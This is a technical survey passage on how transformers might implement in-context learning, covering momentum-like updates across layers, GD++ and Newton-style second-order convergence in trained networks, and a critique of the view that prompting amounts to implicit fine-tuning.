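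A residual connection adds each layer's output to a running sum once, just as plain gradient descent adds each update to the weights once. That sum is the current position. Momentum also needs the velocity, because two runs at the same weight can take different next steps if their velocities differ. At a weight of 1.7, plain gradient descent would add 0.15, while the run in the table adds 0.29 because it reached that weight with a velocity of 0.7.

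A layer receives only the current residual stream, so to implement momentum, the stream would have to hold the velocity separately from the predictions. Each layer would have to shrink the old velocity, add the new gradient and move the predictions by the result. A language model's stream has thousands of dimensions, which is plenty of room for this, but training would have to produce this mechanism.

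Dutta and Sra supply the storage themselves. They give a linear transformer a register $R$, which passes from layer to layer alongside the residual stream $Z$:

$$R_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(Z_\ell) + \gamma_\ell R_{\ell-1}, \qquad Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \frac{\alpha_\ell}{n} R_\ell$$

Setting $\gamma_\ell$ to zero gives ordinary layers. The register has the form needed for conjugate gradient descent (CGD), a relative of momentum that uses the latest gradients to compute how much of the previous direction to keep. In experiments with four layers, five-dimensional inputs and 20 demonstrations, the network performed competitively with CGD. But training fixes $\alpha_\ell$ and $\gamma_\ell$ for all prompts, whereas CGD recomputes them for each one. The trained network therefore runs momentum on a preset schedule, and Dutta and Sra call it only "CGD-like".

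Chain of thought can also store earlier estimates of the weights, because each one stays in the prompt as its own token. The model in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* first learned to copy gradient descent and then trained on the true weights. Over 24 written steps, it closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method that it had not been trained to copy. Without position labels on the written steps, it performed like plain gradient descent, presumably because it could not tell the latest estimate from the older ones. This result does not carry over to depth, because layer 11 in an ordinary stack cannot read the residual stream as it was after layer 9.

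### A velocity inside the input slots

The best theoretical case for momentum across ordinary layers comes from Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*. They use the same tokens as von Oswald and colleagues, and linear attention without feed-forward blocks. They make no assumption about which weights training finds. Their theorem states that after any number of layers $\ell$, the demonstration tokens have the form

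$$x_i^{\ell} = M^{\ell} x_i + y_i u^{\ell}, \qquad y_i^{\ell} = a^{\ell} y_i - \langle w^{\ell}, x_i \rangle$$

and the query token holds $M^{\ell} x_q$ and $-\langle w^{\ell}, x_q \rangle$. The matrix $M^\ell$, the vectors $u^\ell$ and $w^\ell$ and the number $a^\ell$ are the same for every token in the prompt.

The proof uses the fact that a linear attention layer multiplies every token by the same matrix, which it builds from the demonstrations. Each token therefore remains a linear function of its original input and label after any number of layers. The query's label is zero, so the terms with $y_i$ disappear for the query.

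So every layer of such a network contains a linear model with weights $w^\ell$, whose prediction for the query is in the label slot with the sign reversed. In the construction for plain gradient descent, $M^\ell$ is the identity, $u^\ell$ is zero and $a^\ell$ is 1, so each label slot holds the residual. But the theorem alone is little evidence of learning, because it also holds for a network with random weights, where $w^\ell$ need not fit the demonstrations.

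The resemblance to momentum appears when the weight matrices are diagonal. Four numbers then describe a whole layer. They control how strongly inputs and labels each affect the next layer's inputs and labels. Let $w^*$ be the least-squares solution and $\Sigma$ the sum of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the demonstrations. Vladymyrov and colleagues derive the updates

$$u^{\ell+1} = (I - \Lambda^\ell)\,u^\ell + \Gamma^\ell\,\Sigma(a^\ell w^* - w^\ell)$$

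$$w^{\ell+1} = (1 + s^\ell)\,w^\ell - \Pi^\ell\,\Sigma(a^\ell w^* - w^\ell) - \Phi^\ell u^\ell$$

Up to a constant factor, $\Sigma(a^\ell w^* - w^\ell)$ is the gradient of the squared error on the rescaled labels $a^\ell y_i$. So $u$ acts as a velocity. It accumulates gradients from layer to layer, the factor $I - \Lambda^\ell$ can make the old ones decay, and $w$ moves by a multiple of $u$.

The network stores the velocity in the demonstrations' input slots. One layer multiplies the gradient direction by each demonstration's label and adds the result to that demonstration's input. The next layer computes its step from the sum of labels times inputs. Since the inputs now contain the previous gradient, part of that gradient enters the new step.

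Textbook momentum, the heavy-ball method, needs only two numbers, $\beta$ and $\eta$, while these updates use matrices that differ between layers and depend on the demonstrations. Here $w$ also receives a gradient term directly, while in the heavy-ball method it moves only by the velocity. The heavy-ball method also lacks the factors $s^\ell$ and $a^\ell$, which rescale the weights and the labels.

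Another difference appears only in the appendix, in the detailed version of the lemma. The matrix $\Phi^\ell$, which lets the velocity move the weights, is proportional to $\rho$, the sum of squared errors that remain after the best least-squares fit. If the labels contain no noise, $\rho$ is zero, so this term vanishes and the vector $u$ can influence the weights only indirectly, through $\Pi^\ell$. In GD++, the labels never affect the inputs, so $u$ is zero at every layer. The momentum in this lemma therefore cannot explain why GD++ outperforms plain gradient descent on noiseless regression. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove separately that GD++ converges like a second-order method.

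### Prompts with different amounts of noise

The trained networks also differ in how they handle noise. Vladymyrov and colleagues gave each prompt its own noise level, which the network had to infer from 20 demonstrations in ten dimensions. A good solver fits noisier prompts less closely. When the noise level is known, the best method is ridge regression, which does this by penalizing large weights more heavily when the data are noisier.

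They trained single-head networks with one to seven layers, using full weight matrices, diagonal ones, or ones restricted to GD++. The table shows how much each network's loss exceeds that of ridge regression with the true noise level, for prompts without noise and for prompts with a noise standard deviation drawn between 0 and 5. Each number comes from the best of five training runs.

| Layers | GD++, no noise | Diagonal, no noise | GD++, mixed noise | Diagonal, mixed noise |
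|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.768 | 1.767 | 0.907 | 0.906 |
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.265 | 0.366 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.344 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.344 | 0.059 |
| 7 | below 10⁻¹¹ | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.344 | 0.047 |

Without noise, the diagonal network performs about as well as the more constrained GD++ from four layers on. With mixed noise, GD++ stops improving after three layers, at about the level of ridge regression with one fixed penalty for all prompts (0.365). The diagonal network keeps improving and at seven layers slightly beats ridge regression with a tuned estimate of the noise (0.049). A network with full matrices does about as well as the diagonal one. An ordinary gradient method that estimates the noise and then solves the ridge problem needs about 100 iterations to match ridge regression with an untuned noise estimate.

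Vladymyrov and colleagues attribute part of the gain to step sizes that adapt to the noise. If one layer only lets labels affect inputs, with strength $\omega$, and the next takes a gradient step, together they take approximately one gradient step whose length is multiplied by $1 + \omega\rho$. In this set-up $\rho$ averages ten times the noise variance, so when $\omega$ is negative, noisier prompts get shorter steps, much as if the descent had stopped early. With $\omega = -0.005$, the factor would be 0.95 for a noise standard deviation of 1 and 0.55 for a standard deviation of 3.

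But this is nearly the opposite of what the heavy-ball method does. The stored gradient has the reverse sign, so $u$ cancels part of the new step. The diagonal network has another advantage over GD++, because it can shrink its predictions when the labels are large. The comparison removes both abilities together, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from $u$. It does show that trained layers can do more than GD++, though the name "momentum" describes the algebra of the update better than it describes why the update helps.

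### Momentum across tokens

Dai and colleagues use the word for something else. On their implicit fine-tuning view, the value vector of each demonstration token plays the part of a gradient, and successive tokens play the part of successive training steps. Momentum then means averaging over earlier tokens within one layer. They built this into the model by adding a sum to the output of attention at token $t$:

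$$\mathrm{Attn}(V, K, q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \eta^{\,t-i} v_i$$

Here $\eta$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1, so recent tokens count most. They trained two language models with 350 million weights from scratch, one with the extra sum and one without. The extra sum lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 on validation text of length 1,024 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better). With up to 32 demonstrations, it raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to 6.3 points on IMDB film reviews.

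Dai and colleagues take this as further support for their view of attention as gradient descent. The inference is weak because the experiment shows only that the extra sum is useful. If ordinary attention already supplied momentum, we would have less reason to expect adding it to help. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the sum strengthens the model's bias towards recent tokens, which earlier work had found helpful for language modelling.

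The added term is not quite momentum, even on their own account. In linear attention, the implicit update from token $i$ is the matrix $v_i k_i^\top$. Momentum would average these matrices, so its effect would still depend on the query. The added sum leaves out the key and the query, so it contributes the same vector whatever the query is.

A later design makes the inference look weaker still. *Momentum Attention* (2026) describes a method that uses the difference between successive queries, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, and reports that it helps in-context learning. Taking differences emphasises rapid changes between tokens, while the moving average of Dai and colleagues smooths them out. If two nearly opposite operations both help and are both called momentum, the improvement does not show that attention was already running momentum.

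### Transformers with a built-in velocity

Other recent designs do put momentum across layers. In *YuriiFormer*, Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) treat an ordinary GPT-style block as plain gradient descent and add a velocity vector at every token position. Each attention or feed-forward sublayer updates the velocity, which then updates the residual stream. Their main version uses Nesterov's method, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead in the direction of the velocity.

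The gains are consistent. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Nesterov's method lowered the validation loss of a 12-layer model from 2.990 to 2.920, and heavy-ball momentum lowered it to 2.925. Gai and colleagues found a similar drop for heavy-ball momentum, from 3.008 to 2.945, and reached 2.934 with a more flexible variant.

In these papers, however, gradient descent acts on the token vectors, not on an implicit model of the demonstrations. The loss is an "energy" that combines a measure of how similar the vectors are to each other with a separate term for each token. Zimin and colleagues do not claim that real transformers consistently lower or raise any fixed energy, and they call the optimization algorithms "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

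Their accuracy results also suggest that the velocity improves the model in general but does little for in-context learning. In the 24-layer model, Nesterov's method raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, by 1.3 points both with ten demonstrations and with none. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the gain was 3.1 points both with 25 demonstrations and with none.

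Part of the gain may come from the extra weights. Gai and colleagues' best model has about 39 million more weights than the ordinary one, nearly all in a table that sets the initial velocity for each token. Widening an ordinary model to the same size closed about 40% of the gap on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. An ordinary model with 18 layers instead of 12 seemed to close most of it, but interruptions disrupted that run, and Gai and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

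### Looking for velocity in ordinary language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a velocity term in an ordinary language model pretrained on text. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) has the nearest measurement, of what each layer adds to the residual stream. The additions of different layers are so correlated that the effective number of independent updates is below 16% of the number of layers in every model tested.

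Momentum would produce correlated updates, but so would plain gradient descent with small steps. In the example without momentum, the steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 all go in the same direction, although each step depends on earlier ones only through the remaining error. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), a study of the residual stream in a language model, uses "velocity" to mean the difference between the stream at one layer and at the next. Every network has such differences, so the term is not evidence of momentum. To provide that evidence, a study would have to identify a part of the stream that stores the previous update, and show that changing this part alone changes the next update in proportion.

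## Depth as a second-order method

Plain gradient descent and momentum use only the slope of the loss, while second-order methods also use its curvature. For a linear model, let $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ be the second-moment matrix of the demonstrations, which describes the curvature of the squared error, and let $b = \sum_i y_i x_i$. The least-squares weights are $S^{-1}b$. Newton's method, the standard second-order method, reaches them in one step by multiplying the gradient by $S^{-1}$. But a transformer has no operation that inverts a matrix, so it would have to compute the inverse using multiplications and additions.

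### Iterative Newton

Günther Schulz published a way to do this in 1933. It starts with a rough guess $M$ at the inverse and repeats

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$$

At every stage, $Mb$ is an estimate of the weights. For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5 and $b$ is 10. The table starts from $M = 0.1$, the learning rate used in the earlier examples.

| Iterations | M | Weight | Remaining error | Plain gradient steps with the same result |
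|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 25% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 6.25% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 0.39% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.199997 | 1.99997 | 0.0015% | 16 |

The remaining error is $I - MS$, and the update changes it to $(I - MS)^2$. So each iteration squares the error, while a plain gradient step multiplies it by the same factor every time. The match in the last column is exact in any number of dimensions. If $M$ starts as $\eta I$, $k$ iterations give the same weights as $2^k$ plain steps with learning rate $\eta$.

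Predictions alone therefore cannot distinguish three Newton iterations from eight gradient steps, but the two methods would need different numbers of layers. At a condition number of 100, iterative Newton reduces the error a hundredfold in eight iterations, while gradient descent takes about 230 steps, or 45 with momentum.

### Counting powers of S

The same difference shows up in the algebra. Starting from zero, the first three plain steps give

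$$w_1 = \eta b, \qquad w_2 = (2\eta - \eta^2 S)\,b, \qquad w_3 = (3\eta - 3\eta^2 S + \eta^3 S^2)\,b$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the previous estimate by $S$ once, so the highest power of $S$ rises by one. Momentum adds multiples of earlier steps, which changes the coefficients but not the highest power. Conjugate gradient descent uses the coefficients that minimize the loss on the demonstrations, so no other method limited to the same powers can reach a lower loss on them.

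However, $M$ appears twice in $MSM$, so each Newton iteration roughly doubles the highest power of $S$. Two iterations from $\eta I$ give $(4\eta - 6\eta^2 S + 4\eta^3 S^2 - \eta^4 S^3)\,b$, and $k$ iterations reach $S^{2^k-1}$. Twelve steps of any first-order method reach at most $S^{11}$, while twelve Newton iterations reach $S^{4095}$.

High powers are useful because the polynomial has to be close to $1/\lambda$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. A low-degree polynomial can do this if the curvatures are close together or take only a few distinct values, but not if they are spread over a wide range.

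*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) applies this kind of count to depth. The tasks are classification problems with two clusters of points, and the prompts are very long. If the layers of a linear transformer update only the labels, $L$ layers produce combinations of $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \dots, \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the data and $\Sigma$ their covariance. These combinations form a Krylov subspace. Representing the best classifier exactly requires as many powers of $\Sigma$ as there are distinct variances that matter for the task. But in an experiment with ten such variances, a trained two-layer network came close to the best possible error. Low error is therefore weak evidence that a network uses high powers of $\Sigma$, unless low powers cannot solve the problem.

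### How GD++ gets past the limit

The limit of one power per layer assumes that the inputs stay fixed. GD++ avoids this limit by transforming the inputs at every layer as well as updating the labels. After one layer the inputs are $(I - \gamma S)x_i$, and their second-moment matrix is $S(I - \gamma S)^2$, whose highest power is $S^3$. The next layer computes its dot products from these new inputs, so the highest power in the matrix triples with each layer. Three such transformations followed by one gradient step reach $S^{26}$ in the weights, compared with $S^3$ for four plain steps.

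Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that GD++ can converge at the rate of a second-order method. Suppose the curvatures of the demonstrations lie in a known range with condition number $\kappa$. Then some setting of GD++ brings the prediction for a query $x_q$ within $\epsilon \|x_q\| \|w^*\|$ of the least-squares prediction, where $w^*$ are the least-squares weights, and the number of layers it needs is

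$$O(\log \kappa + \log\log 1/\epsilon)$$

In the proof, all layers but the last only transform the inputs, and the last one takes a gradient step. Each transformation sets $\gamma$ to $1/(3\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, which shrinks the largest curvature to four ninths of its value and hardly changes the small ones. From a condition number of 100, successive layers bring it to about 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003. At first each layer roughly halves the condition number, which accounts for the $\log \kappa$. Once it is close to 1, each layer roughly squares its excess over 1, which accounts for the $\log\log 1/\epsilon$. After nine transformations, a gradient step in the tenth layer leaves less than 0.001% of the error, compared with 82% after ten plain steps with the best fixed learning rate.

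The theorem shows only that suitable settings exist, but training seems to produce similar ones. In Vladymyrov and colleagues' noiseless experiments, the factor by which each added layer reduced the loss of GD++ rose with every layer, from about 5 at the second to about 870 at the fifth. Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate should reduce the loss by a similar factor at each step. The sixth and seventh layers brought smaller gains, but the loss was by then so low that numerical precision or the difficulty of training may explain the slowdown.

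Trained weights provide more direct evidence. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They used matrices with condition numbers of around 1,000. One attention head per layer was enough, and its weight products were almost diagonal, so three numbers described a layer. From these numbers, Lutz and colleagues extracted an update rule that reproduced the network's activations at every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. They also prove that the rule has second-order convergence. When the missing block is a single value, the rule is GD++.

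For linear attention, GD++ is both gradient descent and a second-order method, so the two descriptions are compatible. The results are evidence against plain gradient descent, but they are consistent with each layer carrying out one step of gradient descent if the steps can be preconditioned.

### Newton's method in a softmax transformer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a more standard network, with the GPT-2 architecture, 12 layers, eight softmax heads per layer and about 9.5 million weights. They trained it from scratch on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. Plain gradient descent is slow on these data even though the inputs had equal variance in every direction, because random sampling typically gives $S$ a condition number of about 34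 with 40 demonstrations and a far higher one with about 20.

Fu and colleagues measured the progress made by each layer by freezing the network and training a separate linear readout for every layer. The predictions improved with depth. Training new readouts does not by itself explain the improvement, because when the same procedure was applied to an LSTM, an older type of network, the predictions from its first layer were as good as those from its tenth.

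They then compared each layer with known algorithms in two ways. To measure similarity of errors, they listed the prediction errors of the layer and the algorithm at every position in the prompt and computed the cosine between the two lists. To measure similarity of induced weights, they kept the demonstrations fixed, collected predictions for many queries, fitted a linear weight vector to those predictions, and compared its direction with that of the algorithm's weights. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps at which the algorithm was most similar. The table gives these step counts for similarity of errors, using the lowest where several tie.

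| Layer | Iterative Newton | Conjugate gradient | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | about 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 10 | about 7 | 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 | about 200 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 400 |
| 9 | 20 | 37 | 900 |

The entries of 50 are rough because the comparison with plain gradient descent covered only one step and multiples of 50. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer adds about three Newton iterations. The matching number of plain gradient descent steps grows roughly exponentially, so this network cannot be taking one such step per layer. By layer 7, a single layer also matches several steps of conjugate gradient, even though that method uses the best possible coefficients for each power of $S$. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient would solve a 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps, so the entries above 20 probably reflect rounding errors.

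The figure of three iterations per layer depends on where the iteration starts. Fu and colleagues start $M$ at a multiple of $S$ instead of a multiple of the identity. This squares the ratio between the curvatures that the iteration has to even out, which roughly doubles the number of iterations for hard problems. If $M$ starts at a multiple of the identity, $k$ iterations equal $2^k$ plain steps, so the last column can be converted directly. Fifty steps correspond to about 5.6 iterations and 900 to about 9.8, or about 1.4 iterations per layer between layers 6 and 9. The gap to plain descent is exponential with either starting point.

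### A different covariance for every prompt

The most demanding experiment used inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, with the directions chosen at random for each prompt. The network still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had with equal variances. Plain gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do the same.

The random orientation rules out an explanation based on a preconditioner stored in the weights, like the one Ahn and colleagues found, because no single preconditioner fits every orientation. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer fails when the covariance varies randomly from prompt to prompt. Fu and colleagues' network succeeded, so it must have computed its correction from the demonstrations.

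The comparison with plain descent probably makes the problem look harder than it is, though. There are only two distinct variances, so two well-chosen gradient steps would be enough in a very long prompt. Prompts of 40 demonstrations are harder because sampling noise spreads out the curvatures, but these still form two groups. Conjugate gradient can exploit such groups, so it would have been a better baseline than descent with a fixed learning rate.

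### Building Newton's method into layers

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ iterations of Newton's method. Each demonstration's position in the residual stream holds two vectors, the input $x_i$ and the product $M x_i$. An attention layer takes dot products between the stored products and the inputs, which turns $M x_i$ into $(M - \tfrac{1}{2}MSM)\,x_i$. The feed-forward part doubles this, giving exactly one Newton iteration. Three layers at the start set up the first $M$, and five at the end compute the prediction. The width of the residual stream only has to grow in proportion to the input dimension.

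The construction in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) needs two linear attention layers for one iteration on a general matrix, but only one layer if the matrix is symmetric, as $S$ is.

The proof shows that a transformer can implement Newton's method, but it does not describe the trained network. A 12-layer model built this way would complete four iterations, whereas the trained one matched about 20. In the layers that perform the iterations, the construction also replaces softmax with another function and lets every demonstration attend to all the others, including later ones. The trained network used softmax attention and could not attend to later tokens.

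Vladymyrov and colleagues offer their theorem about GD++ as a plausible explanation of these results. The speeds are at least compatible. In their proof, each layer divides a large condition number by about 2.25. In the table, the number of plain gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grows about 2.6-fold per layer between layers 6 and 9. But GD++ is a rule for linear attention, and nobody appears to have found it in the weights of Fu and colleagues' softmax model.

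### Does a matching rate identify the algorithm?

Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates "some second-order method". The number of steps that BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients, needs to match a given layer also grows linearly with depth. The convergence rate therefore rules out slow algorithms but does not distinguish among the fast ones.

Inferring a number of gradient steps from a transformer's error can be misleading, as a much smaller case shows. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small trained transformer whose average squared error, 0.000058, is comparable to that of four gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.5. Yet the network implements a closed-form solution, and judging by a known construction, it seems too simple to run four gradient steps.

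The strongest reply to Fu and colleagues is *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, by Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025). They trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 demonstrations in five dimensions. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient steps did, as in the earlier study. But models with 32 and 64 layers performed almost equally well, with a mean squared error of around $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent continued to an error about a million times lower.

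The stall alone is not decisive. Fu and colleagues had already seen progress slow in their models' last layers, and they suggest that training does little to remove an error that is already tiny. Liu and colleagues identify an obstacle in the architecture. They prove that a single softmax head cannot compute exact squares, and even the eight-layer transformers in their experiments multiplied numbers imprecisely. A network could therefore run an approximate version of a fast algorithm until imprecise multiplication limits its accuracy.

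Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with either Newton's method or gradient descent. They took a 12-layer model and made the weights that generate the labels ten times larger than in training, without changing the distribution of the inputs. Both algorithms are linear in the labels, so the errors should grow tenfold and the mean squared error a hundredfold. The transformer's mean squared error rose by a factor of about $10^8$. The network may behave like a second-order method within the training range, but it has not learned a general procedure for least squares. The single linear layers of von Oswald and colleagues matched gradient descent more closely on this kind of test, since they failed on large inputs in the same way it does.

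### From regression to text

Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with a single head per layer, with 24 layers and with a little noise in the labels. However, all these networks trained only on regression, so every layer was available for that task. When a small neural network with a smooth nonlinearity generated the labels, the first five layers seemed to prepare the data, and only the next few converged exponentially faster than gradient descent.

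A language model has much more preparation to do before it can fit anything to the labels of film reviews. It may also need less precision. Second-order methods have their largest advantage when the problem is ill-conditioned and the answer must be accurate, but a rough fit can be enough to choose between "Positive" and "Negative". Pretraining on text may therefore favor a fast solver much less than training on noiseless regression does.

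## Prompting as fine-tuning of the whole model

Dai and colleagues proposed the implicit fine-tuning view, in which demonstrations act like training on the transformer's own weights, in every attention layer. When layers instead run gradient descent, momentum or Newton's method on an implicit model, the transformer's weights only implement the algorithm. Dai and colleagues tested their view on language models pretrained on text.

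### Attention as a weight update

The argument starts from a linear layer $W_0$ that gradient descent has trained on some earlier inputs $x'_i$. For each input, backpropagation supplies an error signal at the layer's output. Let $e_i$ be that signal multiplied by the negative learning rate. The total update is then $\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i'^\top$, and for a new input $x$ the layer computes

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^\top x)$$

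The sum on the right is linear attention, with $x$ as the query, the earlier inputs as keys and the error signals as values. A trained linear layer therefore gives the same output as the untrained layer plus linear attention over its training examples.

Dai and colleagues apply this identity in reverse. Let the columns of $X'$ be the vectors of the demonstration tokens, and the columns of $X$ those of the query text. Without the softmax and its scaling factor, an attention head computes

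$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\,q$$

The head would apply only the first matrix if there were no demonstrations (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). The second matrix is a sum of terms $(W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top$. It has the same form as $\Delta W$, with the value vector $W_V x'_i$ in place of the error signal. Dai and colleagues call these value vectors "meta-gradients". In their account, the pretrained model produces them in the forward pass and applies them through attention.

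The algebra is correct, but it holds for any values, so it cannot show that the values act as gradients. In the earlier example with the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), a gradient step from zero uses the labels as values and adds a multiple of 1×2 + 2×4 = 10 to the weight. A head with the values 3 and −4 would add a multiple of −5, which moves the weight away from the right answer. Both count as updates to $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$, but only the first lowers the loss. Unlike an error signal, a value vector need not depend on how wrong the current prediction is, because it contains whatever the value matrix extracts from a token.

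The two updates also change different things. The head builds $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ from the query text, so it differs for every query and is not one of the model's weight matrices. Fine-tuning changes $W_K$ and $W_V$, which the head applies to the query text, so its effect on $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ depends on that text. The demonstrations instead add $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$, which is the same for every query because they come first in the prompt and cannot attend to what follows. The two updates could still have similar effects in practice, but only measurements can show that.

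### The similarity tests

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews in SST2, SST5 and MR, and the topic of news articles in AGNews. In Subj they judged whether a sentence is subjective, and in CB whether one statement follows from another. For each task, the researchers drew seven random sets of up to 32 demonstrations and used the best set in the prompts.

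The researchers made fine-tuning resemble prompting as closely as they could. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step on each demonstration, in prompt order and with the same template. They tuned the learning rate separately for each task. They then list four properties that prompting and fine-tuning share: both update $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$, use the same examples, take them in the same order, and act through keys and values. But the last three hold only because the researchers set up the fine-tuning that way.

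Prompting raised accuracy much more than this kind of fine-tuning. Averaged over the six tasks, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% with prompting and to 64% with fine-tuning. The larger model's accuracy rose from 54% to 76% with prompting and to 67% with fine-tuning. The case for a shared mechanism therefore depends on finer comparisons than average accuracy.

| Measure, averaged over six tasks | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights |
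|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also makes | 85.56% | 89.39% |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Similarity of attention maps, prompted and original model | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| Similarity of attention maps, prompted and fine-tuned model | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 |

The first measure, coverage, is based on the test examples that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. It is the percentage of these that the prompted model also got right. Coverage can be high simply because prompting is accurate. With the smaller model, it was 91.8% on SST2. But prompting also got 92.7% of all SST2 examples right, so it must have corrected at least three quarters of the original model's errors. Coverage would be high even if fine-tuning had corrected a random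 selection of those errors. SST5 is better evidence, because coverage there was 66.7% although prompting got only 45.0% of all examples right. Some of that overlap probably comes from examples that are easy for any method to correct. The measure also ignores errors that prompting corrects and fine-tuning does not.

For the second measure, Dai and colleagues recorded each layer's attention output at the last token for the original, prompted and fine-tuned models. They scaled each vector to length one, subtracted the original model's vector from the other two, and took the cosine between the two changes. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random changes scored about 0, so Dai and colleagues concluded that prompting tends to move the output in the same direction as fine-tuning.

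The attention maps are the pre-softmax scores that the last token assigns to the tokens of the query text. With demonstrations in the prompt, these scores resembled the fine-tuned model's more than the original model's. But AGNews alone accounts for more than half of the average rise in similarity in both models, and the larger model showed no rise on SST2 or CB.

A fine-tuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt to attend to, so for the last measure Dai and colleagues used the dot products between the final token's query vector and the training tokens' query vectors in place of attention weights. The ranking of these scores correlated weakly with the ranking of the prompted model's attention weights. They compared this correlation with one for random attention weights, a baseline that two runs of the same network on the same text should easily beat.

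### How unrelated changes can score 1/4

Deutch and colleagues found that scaling the vectors before subtracting them creates similarity where there is none. Let $z$ be the attention output of the original model. Suppose that prompting adds a random vector $r$ to it and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, $z$, $r$ and $r'$ are almost perpendicular to one another. To keep the numbers simple, let the squared length of each random vector be three times that of $z$. By Pythagoras, $z + r$ then has squared length $4\|z\|^2$, so it is twice as long as $z$. Scaling to length one and subtracting gives

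$$\frac{z + r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r - z}{2\|z\|}$$

The same calculation for fine-tuning gives $(r' - z)/2\|z\|$. Both changes now contain $-z$, so they point partly the same way. The dot product of $r - z$ and $r' - z$ is $\|z\|^2$, because all the other products vanish, and each vector has length $2\|z\|$. The cosine is therefore

$$\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\| \cdot 2\|z\|} = \frac{1}{4}$$

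Without the scaling, it would be the cosine between $r$ and $r'$, which is zero.

The score depends on the size of the changes. If each random change makes the output $s$ times as long, the same steps give a cosine of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/s)$. For the published averages of 0.186 and 0.225, $s$ would have to be about 1.6 and 1.8. Scores of this size are therefore no evidence that the real changes were related, though this does not prove that they were unrelated. The random baseline of Dai and colleagues stayed near zero, presumably because their random changes had not gone through the same scaling.

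Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model with three random seeds. The average similarity was 0.187 with the scaling, almost exactly the original result, and 0.102 without it.

Dai and colleagues' comparison of attention maps had a different problem, because both maps include whatever the original model already attends to. A fine-tuned model whose attention changes a lot can therefore score lower than one whose attention hardly changes, even if the direction of its change is closer to that of prompting. Comparing only the changes from the original map gives an average score of 0.267. This is lower than the uncorrected 0.435 but clearly above zero, and it reaches 0.50 on AGNews.

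### The same test on untrained models

Positive similarity would support the view only if it came from something the model had learned. Deutch and colleagues therefore ran the corrected tests on a transformer with random weights, and on one that kept only the trained embeddings (token and position vectors) and layer normalisation. Neither model can learn in context, so any similarity must come from the architecture and the shared text.

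| Task | Attention output: trained | Embeddings only | Untrained | Attention map: trained | Embeddings only | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
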